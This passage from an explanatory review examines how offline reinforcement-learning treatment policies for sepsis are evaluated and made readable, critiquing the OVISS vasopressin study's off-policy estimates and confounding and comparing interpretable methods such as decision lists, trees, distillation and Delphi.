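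Using the same model to choose a policy and to score it can also inflate the score. If the model overrates a treatment by chance, the policy will favour that treatment and the model will then overrate the policy. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) guards against this by training its evaluation models separately from the one that selects treatments. It fits three evaluation models from different random starting points and freezes them before applying them to the 500 test patients. This removes one source of inflated scores, but the models still learn from the same hospital's records.

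*Doubly robust* estimators combine the two approaches. They start from the model's prediction and use weighted real outcomes to correct it. For a single decision the formula is

$$\hat V_{DR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\hat V(s_i) + w_i\left(G_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\right)\right]$$

where the hats mark the model's predictions. For longer stays, the same correction applies at each decision in turn. The name refers to a useful property: with enough data, the estimate is right if either the outcome model or the model of μ is right. In practice both are usually somewhat wrong, and a large weight multiplies any error in the prediction.

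The methods give different results when applied to the six patients. In this example, each stay is a single decision, and the fitted model predicts a value of 60 for every patient.

| Method | Estimate if the sixth patient lives | Estimate if the sixth patient dies |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 133 | −133 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 80 | −80 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 60 | 60 |
| Doubly robust | 93 | −173 |

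A policy's true score must be between −100 and 100, so three of these eight numbers are impossible. The fitted model looks the most sensible only because it does not account for the sixth patient, who is the only informative case.

Some researchers check whether different methods of estimating a policy's value agree. In the stroke study, the doubly robust and fitted estimates differed by 0.055, more than the 0.02 its protocol allowed. The difference shrank to 0.007 when the study used a reward adjusted for confounding. Disagreement is a good reason to distrust a result, but agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the estimates can all depend on the same records. That is the case in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, which reports that its policy beat clinicians on weighted importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and a weighted doubly robust estimate.

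In the earlier example of 200 patients, doctors gave a helpful drug mostly to the severe cases, and the record omitted severity. Suppose a team scores a policy of giving the drug to nobody. Each of the 100 untreated patients gets a weight of 2, so the effective sample size is high, at 100. Of those patients, 18 died, so all the methods above would put the policy's death rate at 18 per cent, when the true rate is 30 per cent. Effective sample size measures how much the estimate depends on a few patients. A high value doesn't rule out hidden confounding, and neither does agreement between methods affected by the same confounding.

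### Reporting an interval when treatments lack support

Another option is to work out how much a guess about rarely given treatments matters, instead of relying on it. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) does this for ICU-Sepsis, a widely used test environment that other researchers built from intensive-care records. Of the 17,825 combinations of its 713 patient states and 25 treatments, only 2,238 appeared in the records more than 20 times. For the other 87 per cent, what happens next in the environment is an assumption.

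The default assumption is that an unsupported treatment works like the average of the supported ones in the same state. Another option is to assume that the patient dies. A policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 78.0 per cent under the first assumption, almost the same as the clinicians' 78.2 per cent, and 0.8 per cent under the second.

Alif and colleagues proved that these assumptions can give a lower and an upper bound. The second assumes certain death, the worst possible outcome, so it always gives a lower bound. The first gives an upper bound if unsupported treatments have "no hidden benefit", meaning that they are no better than the supported treatments they stand in for. Without that condition, the upper bound is the lower bound plus the probability that the policy ever uses an unsupported treatment, since at best every patient who gets one survives. The table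 gives some of their results as survival rates. BCQ is a learning algorithm designed to stay close to the treatments in its data.

| Policy | Lower bound | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only supported treatments | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| BCQ, supported treatments only | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| BCQ, any treatment | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
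| Clinicians | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

One policy certainly beats another in this environment if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. The best supported policy therefore beats unrestricted BCQ whatever effects the missing treatments have. Restricted BCQ beats unrestricted BCQ only if hidden benefit is nearly absent. By the table's figures, about 5 per cent of the largest possible hidden benefit would be enough to overturn that ranking.

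The clinicians' interval is wide because they also give unusual treatments. In the model, 47.6 per cent of patients under their care get at least one unsupported treatment. Without the assumption of no hidden benefit, no policy in the comparison could be shown to beat the clinicians, or even random treatment.

Alif and colleagues then compared policies from 20 learning methods. Among pairs in which at least one policy used unsupported treatments, they could rank 46.3 per cent if they assumed no hidden benefit and 6.6 per cent without that assumption. They also tried the method on a sepsis simulator whose true behaviour they knew, and none of its 152,237 rankings was wrong. Of those, 110,330 were mathematically guaranteed to be right, so the evidence comes from the other 41,907, which relied on the assumption.

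That success depended on knowing exactly what the supported treatments did. When the team estimated those effects from simulated records, as a hospital would have to do from real ones, about one ranking in ten was wrong. Removing diabetes from the patient descriptions raised the error rate to 43.7 per cent. Intervals with a statistical guarantee against estimation error covered 94 to 100 per cent of the possible range, which made them too wide to rank any policies. The method therefore shows how much a ranking depends on invented data, but it leaves out the errors that matter most in patient care. Alif and colleagues recommend publishing both ends of the interval for every policy, marking which comparisons depend on the assumption, and reporting estimation error separately.

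### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

The most prominent recent claim based on off-policy evaluation concerns when to add a second drug for septic shock, the form of sepsis in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Doctors start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add another, vasopressin, if the pressure stays low, but the best time to add it is unsettled. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide when to start vasopressin.

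The team trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and kept 628 others from the same hospitals for internal validation. For external validation they used 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals: 3,056 in Boston, 6,251 in a Pennsylvania hospital system and 910 from a database covering the whole United States. All the patients were already on norepinephrine. The team divided up to 120 hours of each stay into one-hour steps, and at each step the policy chose whether to start vasopressin. It did not set a dose or decide when to stop.

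The reward combined survival with short-term improvement. According to *OVISS*, a critical review by The Bottom Line, a site that appraises intensive-care research, the reward subtracted 20 points for death and added 1 for each hour survived. It also added 1 point each for a fall in lactate, a fall in the norepinephrine dose and a recovery of blood pressure to 65 mmHg, and 3 points for an improvement in the organ-failure score. The discount factor was 0.99.

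In the external hospitals, doctors started vasopressin in 31 per cent of patients, while the policy recommended it for 87 per cent. The policy also tended to recommend starting it earlier in the illness.

| At the start of vasopressin | Doctors | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ-failure score (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

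The columns describe different groups of patients, since the policy would have treated nearly three times as many. The main change is therefore in who gets the drug, more than in the one-hour difference in median start time. In Boston, though, the policy's median start was an hour later than the doctors'.

### What the OVISS scores rest on

Kalimouttou and colleagues used weighted importance sampling and found that the policy scored 31 points higher than the doctors' care (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 internal validation patients, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). These patients came from the same hospitals as the training data, where good results should be easiest to get. Their result doesn't contradict the 31-point difference, but it barely supports it.

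The main text gives no effective sample size, so it is unclear how many patients the external result rests on. The policy recommended vasopressin for 8,884 of the 10,217 patients, and doctors gave it to 3,186, so at least 5,698 patients never got the drug the policy recommended. Even among the 2,362 patients who got vasopressin and for whom the policy also recommended it, only 338 started it in the recommended hour. Under strict matching, most patients would have a weight of zero. The Bottom Line notes that the team did not report how accurate its model of the doctors' choices was, which matters because the weights can multiply over 120 hours.

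It is also hard to say what 31 points would mean for a patient. The differences for the separate parts of the reward ranged from 25 to 35 and add up to far more than 31, so they aren't shares of the total. The reward also ranks some outcomes strangely. The Bottom Line notes that a patient who leaves intensive care in good health after 24 hours scores the same for survival as one who dies there after 44 hours. Even with discounting, a patient who dies after five days earns about 64 points, counting only hours survived and death, while one who leaves alive after a day earns about 21.

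In *ABC'S of AI*, a guide that uses OVISS as its worked example, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern that repeated small rewards could outweigh the penalty for death. They also argue that the OVISS team should have tried discount factors of 0.5 to 0.7, because the ones it tried, from 0.90 to 0.99, all strongly favoured the long term. This argument is less convincing, because with hourly steps a factor of 0.90 gives a reward a day away only 8 per cent of its full weight.

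The second line of evidence concerns death directly. For each hour, the team recorded whether the doctors did what the policy would have done, then compared the odds of dying in hospital, weighting the patients to balance recorded differences between them. The odds of death were lower when doctors agreed with the policy (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing a machine to do the kidneys' work were much lower (0.47), while the odds of mechanical ventilation were the same (1.00).

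This avoids the odd reward scale and uses many more patients, because a doctor can agree with the policy in some hours and not in others. But it has the same weakness as the AI Clinician's comparison of doses, since patients whose doctors agreed with the policy may have been less ill in ways the records missed. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest that early vasopressin may also reflect closer monitoring.

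### How much confounding would explain the result?

An *E-value* states how strong a missing factor would have to be to account for an association entirely. It is the smallest risk ratio that the factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond everything already adjusted for. With RR for the observed risk ratio, turned upside down if it is below 1, the standard formula is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

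When an outcome is common, as death is here, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. An odds ratio of 0.81 becomes 1/√0.81 = 1.11, and

$$E = 1.11 + \sqrt{1.11 \times 0.11} \approx 1.46$$

which is the figure the team published. The same calculation for the cautious end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives about 1.27. A factor of that strength would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

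Suppose doctors cleared the source of infection early in some patients, for example by draining an abscess. If those patients were 1.46 times as likely as the others to receive the treatment the policy recommends, and the others were 1.46 times as likely to die, early clearance could explain the whole association between following the policy and lower mortality. The article describes a factor that raises both agreement with the policy and mortality, but such a factor would make the policy look worse than it is. A factor can explain an apparent benefit only if it raises one and lowers the other.

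The records did not include the source of infection or when doctors brought it under control. Murray and colleagues also list antibiotics and culture results as missing, and conclude that relatively small unrecorded differences could influence the findings. An E-value can't show that such a factor exists, but 1.46 is a modest threshold in a disease where prompt treatment of the infection matters so much.

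Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran two falsification tests, analyses that should show no effect if the method is sound. The first replaced the outcome, death, with death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, and gave an odds ratio of 1.17 (interval 0.94 to 1.44). The second replaced the policy with a rule that starts vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock begins, and gave an odds ratio of 1.10 (interval 0.94 to 1.30).

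As the team had hoped, neither test gave a significant result, but the second is more reassuring. The first could expose a fault in the calculations but is unlikely to reveal a missing measure of severity, because sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd hours than in even ones. The second shows that the method doesn't find a benefit for every rule about vasopressin, though it would be stronger evidence if starting at two hours were known to have no effect.

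The team also compared its policy with three simple rules, such as starting the drug when lactate exceeds 4, and found that following these rules was associated with higher odds of death. Murray and colleagues argue that the rules start the drug too late for a fair comparison. They suggest starting it when lactate exceeds 2, when the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.25, or six hours after the onset of shock. If one of these alternatives did as well as the learned policy, hospitals would have little reason to prefer the policy.

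### Results that changed with the settings

The mortality result was sensitive to choices that have no obviously right answer. It was no longer statistically significant when the time steps were two hours instead of one, or when the parts of the reward had equal weight. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11, which includes 1 (no effect). Adding details of the hospital and the unit gave an odds ratio of 0.87 in the Pennsylvania patients, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. The article describes this as consistent with the main finding, which is fair for the estimate, but this interval also includes 1.

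A policy may still be better if its measured benefit is no longer statistically significant, and changing the reward trains a different policy, which may be worse. But nobody knows whether one-hour steps and the original reward points are the correct choices, so a doctor would have to trust those settings as well as the data in order to trust the policy.

The Bottom Line suggests that the training method, fitted Q-iteration, may be a cause because it did not penalise treatments that doctors had never given in a particular state. The policy could therefore favour vasopressin where the drug's estimated benefit was mostly extrapolated. This is a serious possibility because the policy's recommendations differ so much from normal practice. That difference could also mean that a few patients had very large weights in the mortality analysis. The team capped those weights, but The Bottom Line could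 not find how many.

### Does earlier vasopressin help?

Clinicians drew different lessons from OVISS. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a commentary from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, called the study outstanding and said it strengthened earlier observational evidence for starting vasopressin sooner. Lesnick, summarising it for other clinicians, found it interesting but not a reason to change practice. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care specialist Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS did not show the algorithm to be better than clinicians at these decisions, but she took it to show that patients do better when vasopressin starts earlier and at lower norepinephrine doses.

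Achamallah's distinction is sensible, but both conclusions depend on the same association. If confounding explains the benefit of agreeing with the policy, it may also explain the benefit of starting early. A study by Sacha and colleagues, described in Rimawi (2025), *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, makes this plausible. It covered 1,409 patients from two of the databases that OVISS used. Patients who started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 28 µg/min had nearly twice the odds of death of those who started at 9. Once the analysis accounted for norepinephrine dose and lactate, the time since shock began made no significant difference. The simplest explanation is that patients on high doses were sicker, so a comparison that doesn't fully capture severity will favour early treatment. OVISS did adjust for dose and lactate, but this may not have captured severity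 fully.

Randomised trials are a reason for caution about the OVISS benefit, which Murray and colleagues regard as larger than expected. They cite pooled evidence on vasopressin and related drugs with a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). Those trials mostly tested whether to add the drug, while OVISS studied when to add it. Murray and colleagues therefore allow that a well-timed start could still do better than the average in the trials.

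The kidney result also calls for caution. *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk of renal replacement therapy in norepinephrine-treated patients with cirrhosis* (2026) compared patients who got vasopressin within six hours of starting norepinephrine with those who did not, and found no kidney benefit in two databases. The study can't refute OVISS, because its patients had cirrhosis and not all of them had sepsis. But it makes the halving of the odds seem less likely to be a general effect of the drug.

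Kalimouttou and colleagues called for randomised trials before anyone uses the policy at the bedside, and acknowledged that confounding might have obscured the true effects. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* was bolder, describing a narrow window for each patient and worse outcomes if the drug started even earlier than the policy advised. The closest result in the study's main article is for the two-hour rule, and its interval was compatible with no difference.

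A trial is now testing part of the question. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that switch between two strategies in a random order. The hospitals recommend vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min under one strategy and 0.4 µg/kg/min under the other. The main outcome is death within 28 days. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 2,050 participants and a primary completion date of July 2026. Because the strategy in use when a patient arrives is random, a difference in deaths would be far better evidence about whether to start early than any reweighting of old records. The trial would not test the learned policy, which considers much more than the norepinephrine dose.

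## Which policies can a clinician read in full?

Estimates of a policy's value from past records are so uncertain that a clinician's reading of the policy is a valuable second check. A clinician who can see the rules can reject a policy that gives more fluid to a patient whose lungs are already full of it, however high its estimated value. Clinicians can only do this if the policy is short and written in clinical terms.

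### Decision lists

A decision list is a series of if-then clauses. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first clause that applies. Here is an invented one for the woman on the vasopressor drip:

1. If lactate is above 4 mmol/L, raise the dose.
2. Otherwise, if mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg, raise the dose.
3. Otherwise, if mean arterial pressure is above 75 mmHg, lower the dose.
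4. Otherwise, hold the dose.

A patient with a lactate of 2 and a pressure of 68 stays on her current dose. An intensive-care doctor could find several faults in this list within a minute, without using statistics. A patient with a pressure of 95 and a lactate of 5 gets more of the drug, because the first clause applies before the third can lower the dose. That patient's lactate may be high because too much vasopressor has cut blood flow to the gut, in which case a higher dose does more damage. The second clause raises the dose even for someone who is bleeding and needs a transfusion. The list also omits heart rhythm and sets no maximum dose.

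Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, learn such lists from data in two steps. They first estimate Q-values with a flexible regression, working backwards from the last stage of treatment. Choosing the treatment with the highest Q-value for each patient gives a policy that nobody can read. The program then replaces that policy one clause at a time. If a clause would give treatment *a* to every patient in a group R, its estimated cost is

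$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,x_i\in R}\left[\max_{a'}\hat Q(x_i,a')-\hat Q(x_i,a)\right]$$

which the team calls the "price paid for interpretability". Suppose a clause covers 40 of 100 patients. Its treatment is the best one for 30 of them, and the other ten would each have scored 2 points more on something else. The price is 20 points shared among 100 patients, or 0.2 each.

The program favors clauses that have a low penalty, cover many patients and use few measurements, with a limit of two per clause. Without the preference for coverage, it could pick a clause that has no penalty because it applies to almost nobody. The program repeats the search among the patients who still have no recommendation, until the list covers everyone or reaches its maximum length.

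The team tried this on a randomised trial of antidepressants for bipolar depression, in which every patient also took a mood stabiliser. The list for the first stage recommended bupropion if the depression score was above 8.625, paroxetine if the score was at most 4.875 and the patient was not white, and a placebo for everyone else. A psychiatrist would probably question the clause about race first. It could be a chance result in a small group, or race could be a proxy for something else, such as earlier access to care. Zhang, Laber and colleagues see their lists mainly as hypotheses for further research, and this clause is a good reason to use them that way.

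### Decision trees

A decision list is a tree with a single long branch. A general decision tree can branch further on both sides of each split, so it can express more with fewer questions per patient. Tao, Wang and Almirall (2018), in *Tree-based reinforcement learning for estimating optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, grow one tree for each stage of treatment, again starting from the last stage. They choose splits using weighted outcomes corrected by a regression model, as in the doubly robust estimates described earlier.

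Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, use trees to describe how doctors already decide. Their program learns to predict the doctor's action and never sees a reward. An ordinary tree sends each patient either left or right at a question. POETREE computes a probability of going right,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

where *x* holds the patient's measurements, *w* their weights and *b* a constant. Small changes in the weights now cause small changes in the predictions, so the program can tune all the questions together, as it would tune a neural network. It starts with one question and tries adding another at each ending. It keeps the new question if the tree then predicts better on patients set aside for checking, and finally it prunes branches that few patients reach. To make a question readable, the team can keep only the measurement with the largest weight and turn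 it into a simple threshold.

Each leaf of the tree also produces a summary of the patient's history, which is fed into the tree at the next visit. The tree can then treat a newly abnormal result differently from a long-standing one. But the summary is a set of numbers with no clinical names, and it changes the tree from visit to visit. A clinician can therefore read the tree for one patient at one visit more easily than the whole policy.

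POETREE predicted whether a doctor would order a brain scan at visits by 1,625 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Accuracy is measured by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a scan as likelier at a random visit that had one than at a random visit that didn't, so guessing scores 50 per cent. POETREE scored 62, a neural network that reads the patient's history scored 59, and an ordinary tree that sees only the current visit scored 53. Five British clinicians rated how well they could understand each model's decisions, giving the ordinary tree 9.3 out of ten, POETREE 8.3 and the neural network 0.3.

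POETREE was therefore far easier to understand than the network and no less accurate. But a score of 62 still leaves much of the doctors' behaviour unexplained, so a reader could follow every branch and still have little idea why doctors order scans.

### Choosing among common treatments

A readable model of current practice can also be the starting point for a new policy. Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, fit a tree that predicts doctors' choices, so that each ending holds patients whom doctors treat in similar ways. The new policy may use only the *k* most common treatments in each group:

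$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\hat\mu(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'\in\text{Top-}k}\hat\mu(a'\mid s)}$$

Here μ̂ is the tree's estimate of how often doctors choose a treatment, and any treatment outside the top *k* has a probability of zero. Suppose that in patients like ours, doctors keep the dose the same in 60 per cent of cases, raise it in 30 per cent and lower it in 10 per cent. With *k* = 1, the policy always keeps the dose the same. With *k* = 2, it keeps the dose the same two-thirds of the time and raises it the other third of the time. In practice, the doctor would choose between the two, using these probabilities as a guide.

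This restriction also makes the policy easier to evaluate. The policy never recommends a rare treatment, so the importance sampling weights stay small. When a doctor's choice matches the policy, importance sampling multiplies the patient's weight by 1/0.6, or 1.67, if *k* is 1, and by 1/0.9, or 1.11, if *k* is 2.

Matsson and colleagues tested the idea on the records of 11,482 patients with sepsis, using the AI Clinician's dose options and its scale from −100 to 100. The table gives averages over 50 random splits of the data.

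| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common treatments | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best average outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 7 |
| Four reinforcement learning policies | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2 to 19 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 2 |

Random treatment has the highest estimated value, which shows that scores based on the equivalent of two patients' data mean little. Among the new policies in the table, only the one that uses the three most common treatments has solid statistical support, and its estimated gain over current practice is small.

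Even that gain may not be real. Doctors tend to choose unusual treatments for unusual patients. If those patients were sicker in ways that weren't recorded, a policy that drops the unusual treatments will look better even if it helps no one.

A policy built this way also can't correct a mistake that most doctors make. In the earlier example of 200 patients, a drug helped everyone but doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. If the records include severity, the most common treatment is the drug for severe cases and no drug for mild ones. Following that policy for every patient would prevent one of the 51 deaths, while treating everyone would prevent six. Matsson and colleagues' outcome-guided version, which picks the common treatment with the best average result, would recommend the drug for everyone. But the team warns that hidden confounding is a particular danger for this version. If the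 records left out severity, it would withhold the drug from everyone.

The method did better in rheumatoid arthritis, where patients see a doctor every few months and usually stay on the same drug. In a single tree, most of the questions were about the previous drug, and the rest were repeated in several branches. The team therefore grew separate trees for whether the drug changes and which drug comes next. In 1,565 patients, the policy of always choosing the most common treatment had an effective sample size of 406, compared with 779 for current practice and at most about 7 for the reinforcement learning policies. The estimated benefit of the most-common-treatment policy was 1.8 points on a disease-activity score where 10 is the top of the "low" range.

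### Advising only where doctors disagree

A policy can also be short because it stays silent most of the time. The hypotension study by Zhang and colleagues looked for situations in which doctors treat similar patients differently, and gave advice only there. To find them, the team first had to define "similar". They trained a program to predict treatment from a similarity score,

$$k(x,x')=\exp\Big(-\sum_j w_j^2\,(x_j-x'_j)^2\Big)$$

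which is 1 for identical patients and falls as they differ. Training sets the weights, so a difference in a measurement counts heavily if doctors' choices depend on it. Two patients were neighbours if they scored at least 0.95. A treatment counted as a real option if at least 20 neighbours had received it, and a moment with two or more such options became a decision point.

The team then grouped the decision points, splitting any group in which patients given different treatments differed too much. This reduced 102,844 hourly records of low blood pressure to the 19 situations described earlier. A doctor can see all 19 on one page, with the patients' average measurements, the usual treatments and the policy's recommendations.

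This reading revealed advice that the clinicians questioned. In two of the situations, the policy recommended both fluids and a vasopressor for patients who had already received high doses of vasopressors. Patients in one of these groups had also received a lot of fluid and needed high levels of oxygen, so more fluid could have ended up in their lungs. In the two situations with the lowest blood pressure, two of the three learned policies recommended no treatment. The team suggests that these patients may have done badly whatever doctors did, so treating them showed little benefit during training. That explanation is plausible, but withholding treatment on this basis would be dangerous on a ward. If clinicians couldn't read the policy, the same advice could go unnoticed.

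The team also read the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the policy's advice. The notes recorded plans, such as reducing the vasopressor as tolerated, but gave no reasons for particular choices. Inspection can therefore show that a doctor and a policy disagree, but not which was right.

The policies scored better than current practice on weighted importance sampling, with effective sample sizes of 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. The policies' sample sizes are high partly because the method removes every hour outside the 19 situations, which leaves fewer probability ratios to multiply together. Zhang and colleagues hope that, after further testing, such advice could become a guideline that needs no computer at the bedside. A doctor can't work out the similarity score by hand, so someone would first have to replace it with simple thresholds and check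 how often they put a patient in the wrong group.

### Copying a deep policy into a tree

Distillation trains a simpler model to copy a neural network policy that nobody can read. A program feeds patient states into the network, records the treatment it recommends for each, and fits a shallow decision tree to the resulting pairs. Lan, Yu and Charles (2025) did this for sepsis in *From Black Box to Bedside*. They first trained deep Q-networks on intensive-care records, in some versions with a penalty for departing from what doctors did. The penalty raised agreement with clinicians from 0.231 to 0.906, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, without lowering the policy's estimated value. Shallow trees then copied the learned policies with a fidelity of at least 0.998.

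Small differences in fidelity matter over a long stay. If a tree matches the original at 95 per cent of steps, and the mismatches are independent, it matches over all 24 hourly steps of a day only 29 per cent of the time:

$$0.95^{24}\approx 0.29 \qquad\qquad 0.998^{24}\approx 0.95$$

Real mismatches tend to cluster, because a tree that lacks, for example, a question about kidney function will go wrong in the same patients. More stays would then match completely than if the mismatches were spread evenly, but some patients would repeatedly get the wrong advice.

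Average fidelity can also be high when a tree misses the decisions that matter most. If a policy holds the dose 95 per cent of the time, a tree that always holds it has 95 per cent fidelity but misses every dose change. The sepsis trees seem to avoid this problem. The network disagreed with doctors on about 9.4 per cent of decisions, and the trees differed from the network on at most 0.2 per cent. Assuming these figures describe the same policy and patients, even if every mismatch fell among the network's disagreements with doctors, the trees still matched the network on about 98 per cent of those disagreements.

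Fidelity matters most when the hospital uses the network and the doctor reads the tree. If the hospital uses the tree, the doctor is reading the actual policy, and how well patients do under it matters more than fidelity. A tree can perform well without copying every action the network takes. On the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that trees generally copied a deep network more closely as they grew, up to a depth of eight questions, and that they could match its performance. But few people could take in a whole tree that deep. A faithful tree also copies the network's mistakes, including any that come from confounding.

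### Delphi: rules mixed with a neural network

*Neuro-symbolic* systems combine a neural network with explicit rules. *Delphi* (Tao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) is one such system for sepsis. It sorts measurements into categories such as "low" and "high" and groups them by organ system. It also uses a graph of possible causal links between measurements, with a different starting graph for each type of organ failure. A neural network estimates Q-values from the categories and the graph.

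Some of Delphi's rules come from clinical guidelines. The rest come from a network that the team trained beforehand, which makes them a form of distillation. One example recommends a medium dose of vasopressor if blood pressure is low and lactate is high. Delphi scores how well each condition fits. For a patient with a pressure of 55 and a lactate of 3.8, the article gives rounded scores of 0.9 and 0.7. Delphi multiplies them by its confidence in the rule, here 0.8:

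$$0.9\times0.7\times0.8=0.504$$

It then combines this support with the network's Q-values to choose a treatment, and a language model writes an explanation. A doctor can read each rule, but can't work out the final recommendation from the rules alone. The confidence in each rule also comes from training, so even a guideline rule works more as one input to the choice than as a prohibition.

Tao, Qin and colleagues tested Delphi on 4,189 intensive-care records and compared it with three earlier methods, each in two versions. Delphi scored highest on weighted importance sampling, with 1.47 against 0.94 for the next best. When the team averaged the same estimate over 100 random resamples of the patients, Delphi's score fell to 0.78 and it came fourth of seven. The drop suggests that a few patients strongly influenced the original score. The effect of the rules is just as uncertain, because removing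 them lowered the original score from 1.47 to 0.91 but slightly raised the resampled one, from 0.78 to 0.80.

Eight intensive-care physicians then rated treatments for 50 patients with sepsis, without being told whether each came from Delphi or from the patient's own doctors. On a seven-point scale, Delphi's treatments scored 5.40 for understandability and the doctors' scored 4.96. For safety, the scores were 5.01 and 4.54. The physicians would have adopted 83.75 per cent of Delphi's treatments and 78 per cent of the doctors'.

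With only eight raters, differences of about half a point could reflect a few people's habits. The physicians spent 12.1 seconds on each of Delphi's suggestions and 4.2 seconds on each of the doctors'. Tao, Qin and colleagues take the extra time as a sign of reflection, but Delphi's suggestions may have been longer, and a visible difference in format would have undermined the blinding. In a further comparison of 30 items, Delphi scored 4.8 for understandability, and a reinforcement learning system that gave no explanations scored 4.5. The two systems' treatments differed as well as their explanations, so the gain can't be attributed to either one.

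Physicians who rejected Delphi's advice most often said that it left out key factors (30 per cent), seemed too simple (25 per cent) or was not clearly explained (20 per cent). All these ratings measure what doctors thought of the proposed treatments, and no patient was treated on Delphi's advice.

### What readability costs

Requiring a policy to be a readable short list can lower the best achievable performance but cannot raise it, because the short lists are already among the policies to choose from. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* says that flexible machine learning methods usually predict better, but leaves them out because their rules are hard to interpret and use. In *Learning sparse symbolic policies for sepsis treatment*, Pettit, Petersen and colleagues describe neural networks that control simulated sepsis successfully but are too opaque for a clinic.

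The argument assumes that a program can find the best policy. With limited data, a flexible method may fit chance patterns that a short list is too simple to fit. A policy also only needs to rank the treatments correctly. Even if two drugs have complicated effects on survival, one may be better for everyone over 60 and the other for everyone younger, in which case age alone is enough to choose between them.

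The table gives some measured gaps. The first two rows are average outcomes in simulations by Zhang, Laber and colleagues, and the rest are AUROC scores for predicting what real doctors did. Higher is better in every row.

| Task | Readable model | Harder to read |
|---|---|---|
| Ten treatment stages, 400 simulated patients | 26.80 (list) | 24.73 (random forest) |
| Two treatment stages, 100 simulated patients | 6.63 (list) | 6.70 (random forest) |
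| Arthritis drugs | 94.9 (separate trees) | 91.8 (neural network) |
| Sepsis doses | 86.8 (separate trees) | 88.1 (neural network) |
| Brain scans | 62 (POETREE) | 59 (neural network) |
| Antibiotics in intensive care | 68 (POETREE) | 67 (neural network) |

A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. In the ten-stage simulation, the list outperformed the forest by 5.85 points with 100 patients and by 2.07 with 400, which is consistent with simplicity helping most when data are scarce. But the list started from a different kind of regression, which may explain part of the gap. A cleaner test would compare each list with the flexible policy it replaced.

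In these comparisons, readable policies performed at most slightly worse than unreadable ones, and sometimes better. But none of the comparisons measured the effect on real patients, and a model that accurately predicts doctors' choices may be predicting bad ones. The evidence shows that a readable treatment policy can perform well, but it isn't enough to show that a hospital would lose nothing by choosing one.

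### Readable measurements can describe a patient badly

The clinicians who rated POETREE found the ordinary decision tree easiest to understand. Each of its questions was about a familiar measurement, such as temperature or white cell count. But it predicted antibiotic prescriptions no better than chance. It used only current values and couldn't show a trend, while doctors also knew what had happened before. The list for our patient has the same limitation.

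A few well-chosen summaries of the patient's history can fix much of this. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2025) compared ways of describing that history in four areas of care, including sepsis and rheumatoid arthritis. Readable models that used recent information and a few simple summaries of the past predicted treatment about as well as black-box models. For our patient, such summaries might be the change in blood pressure since the last decision and the total fluid she has had in the past day, both of which a doctor can read as easily as the blood pressure itself.

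Matsson also points out that statistics can't verify whether a description of the patient includes every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome, but a readable model helps people reason about this. A doctor who sees that a sepsis policy doesn't take into account where the infection is or whether a surgeon has drained it can ask whether the records contained that information.

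## What can be learned about a policy too complex to read?

A neural network that recommends vasopressor doses can contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, and a doctor would learn nothing by reading them. If no short decision tree copies the network faithfully, the hospital has to rely on other kinds of post hoc explanation, which differ in what they show about the network.

| Explanation | What it computes | Question it answers |
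|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Each measurement's share of the policy's output | Which measurements led to this recommendation? |
| Q-value gap | Difference in estimated value between the recommended and next-best treatments | How far ahead is this treatment, by the policy's own estimates? |
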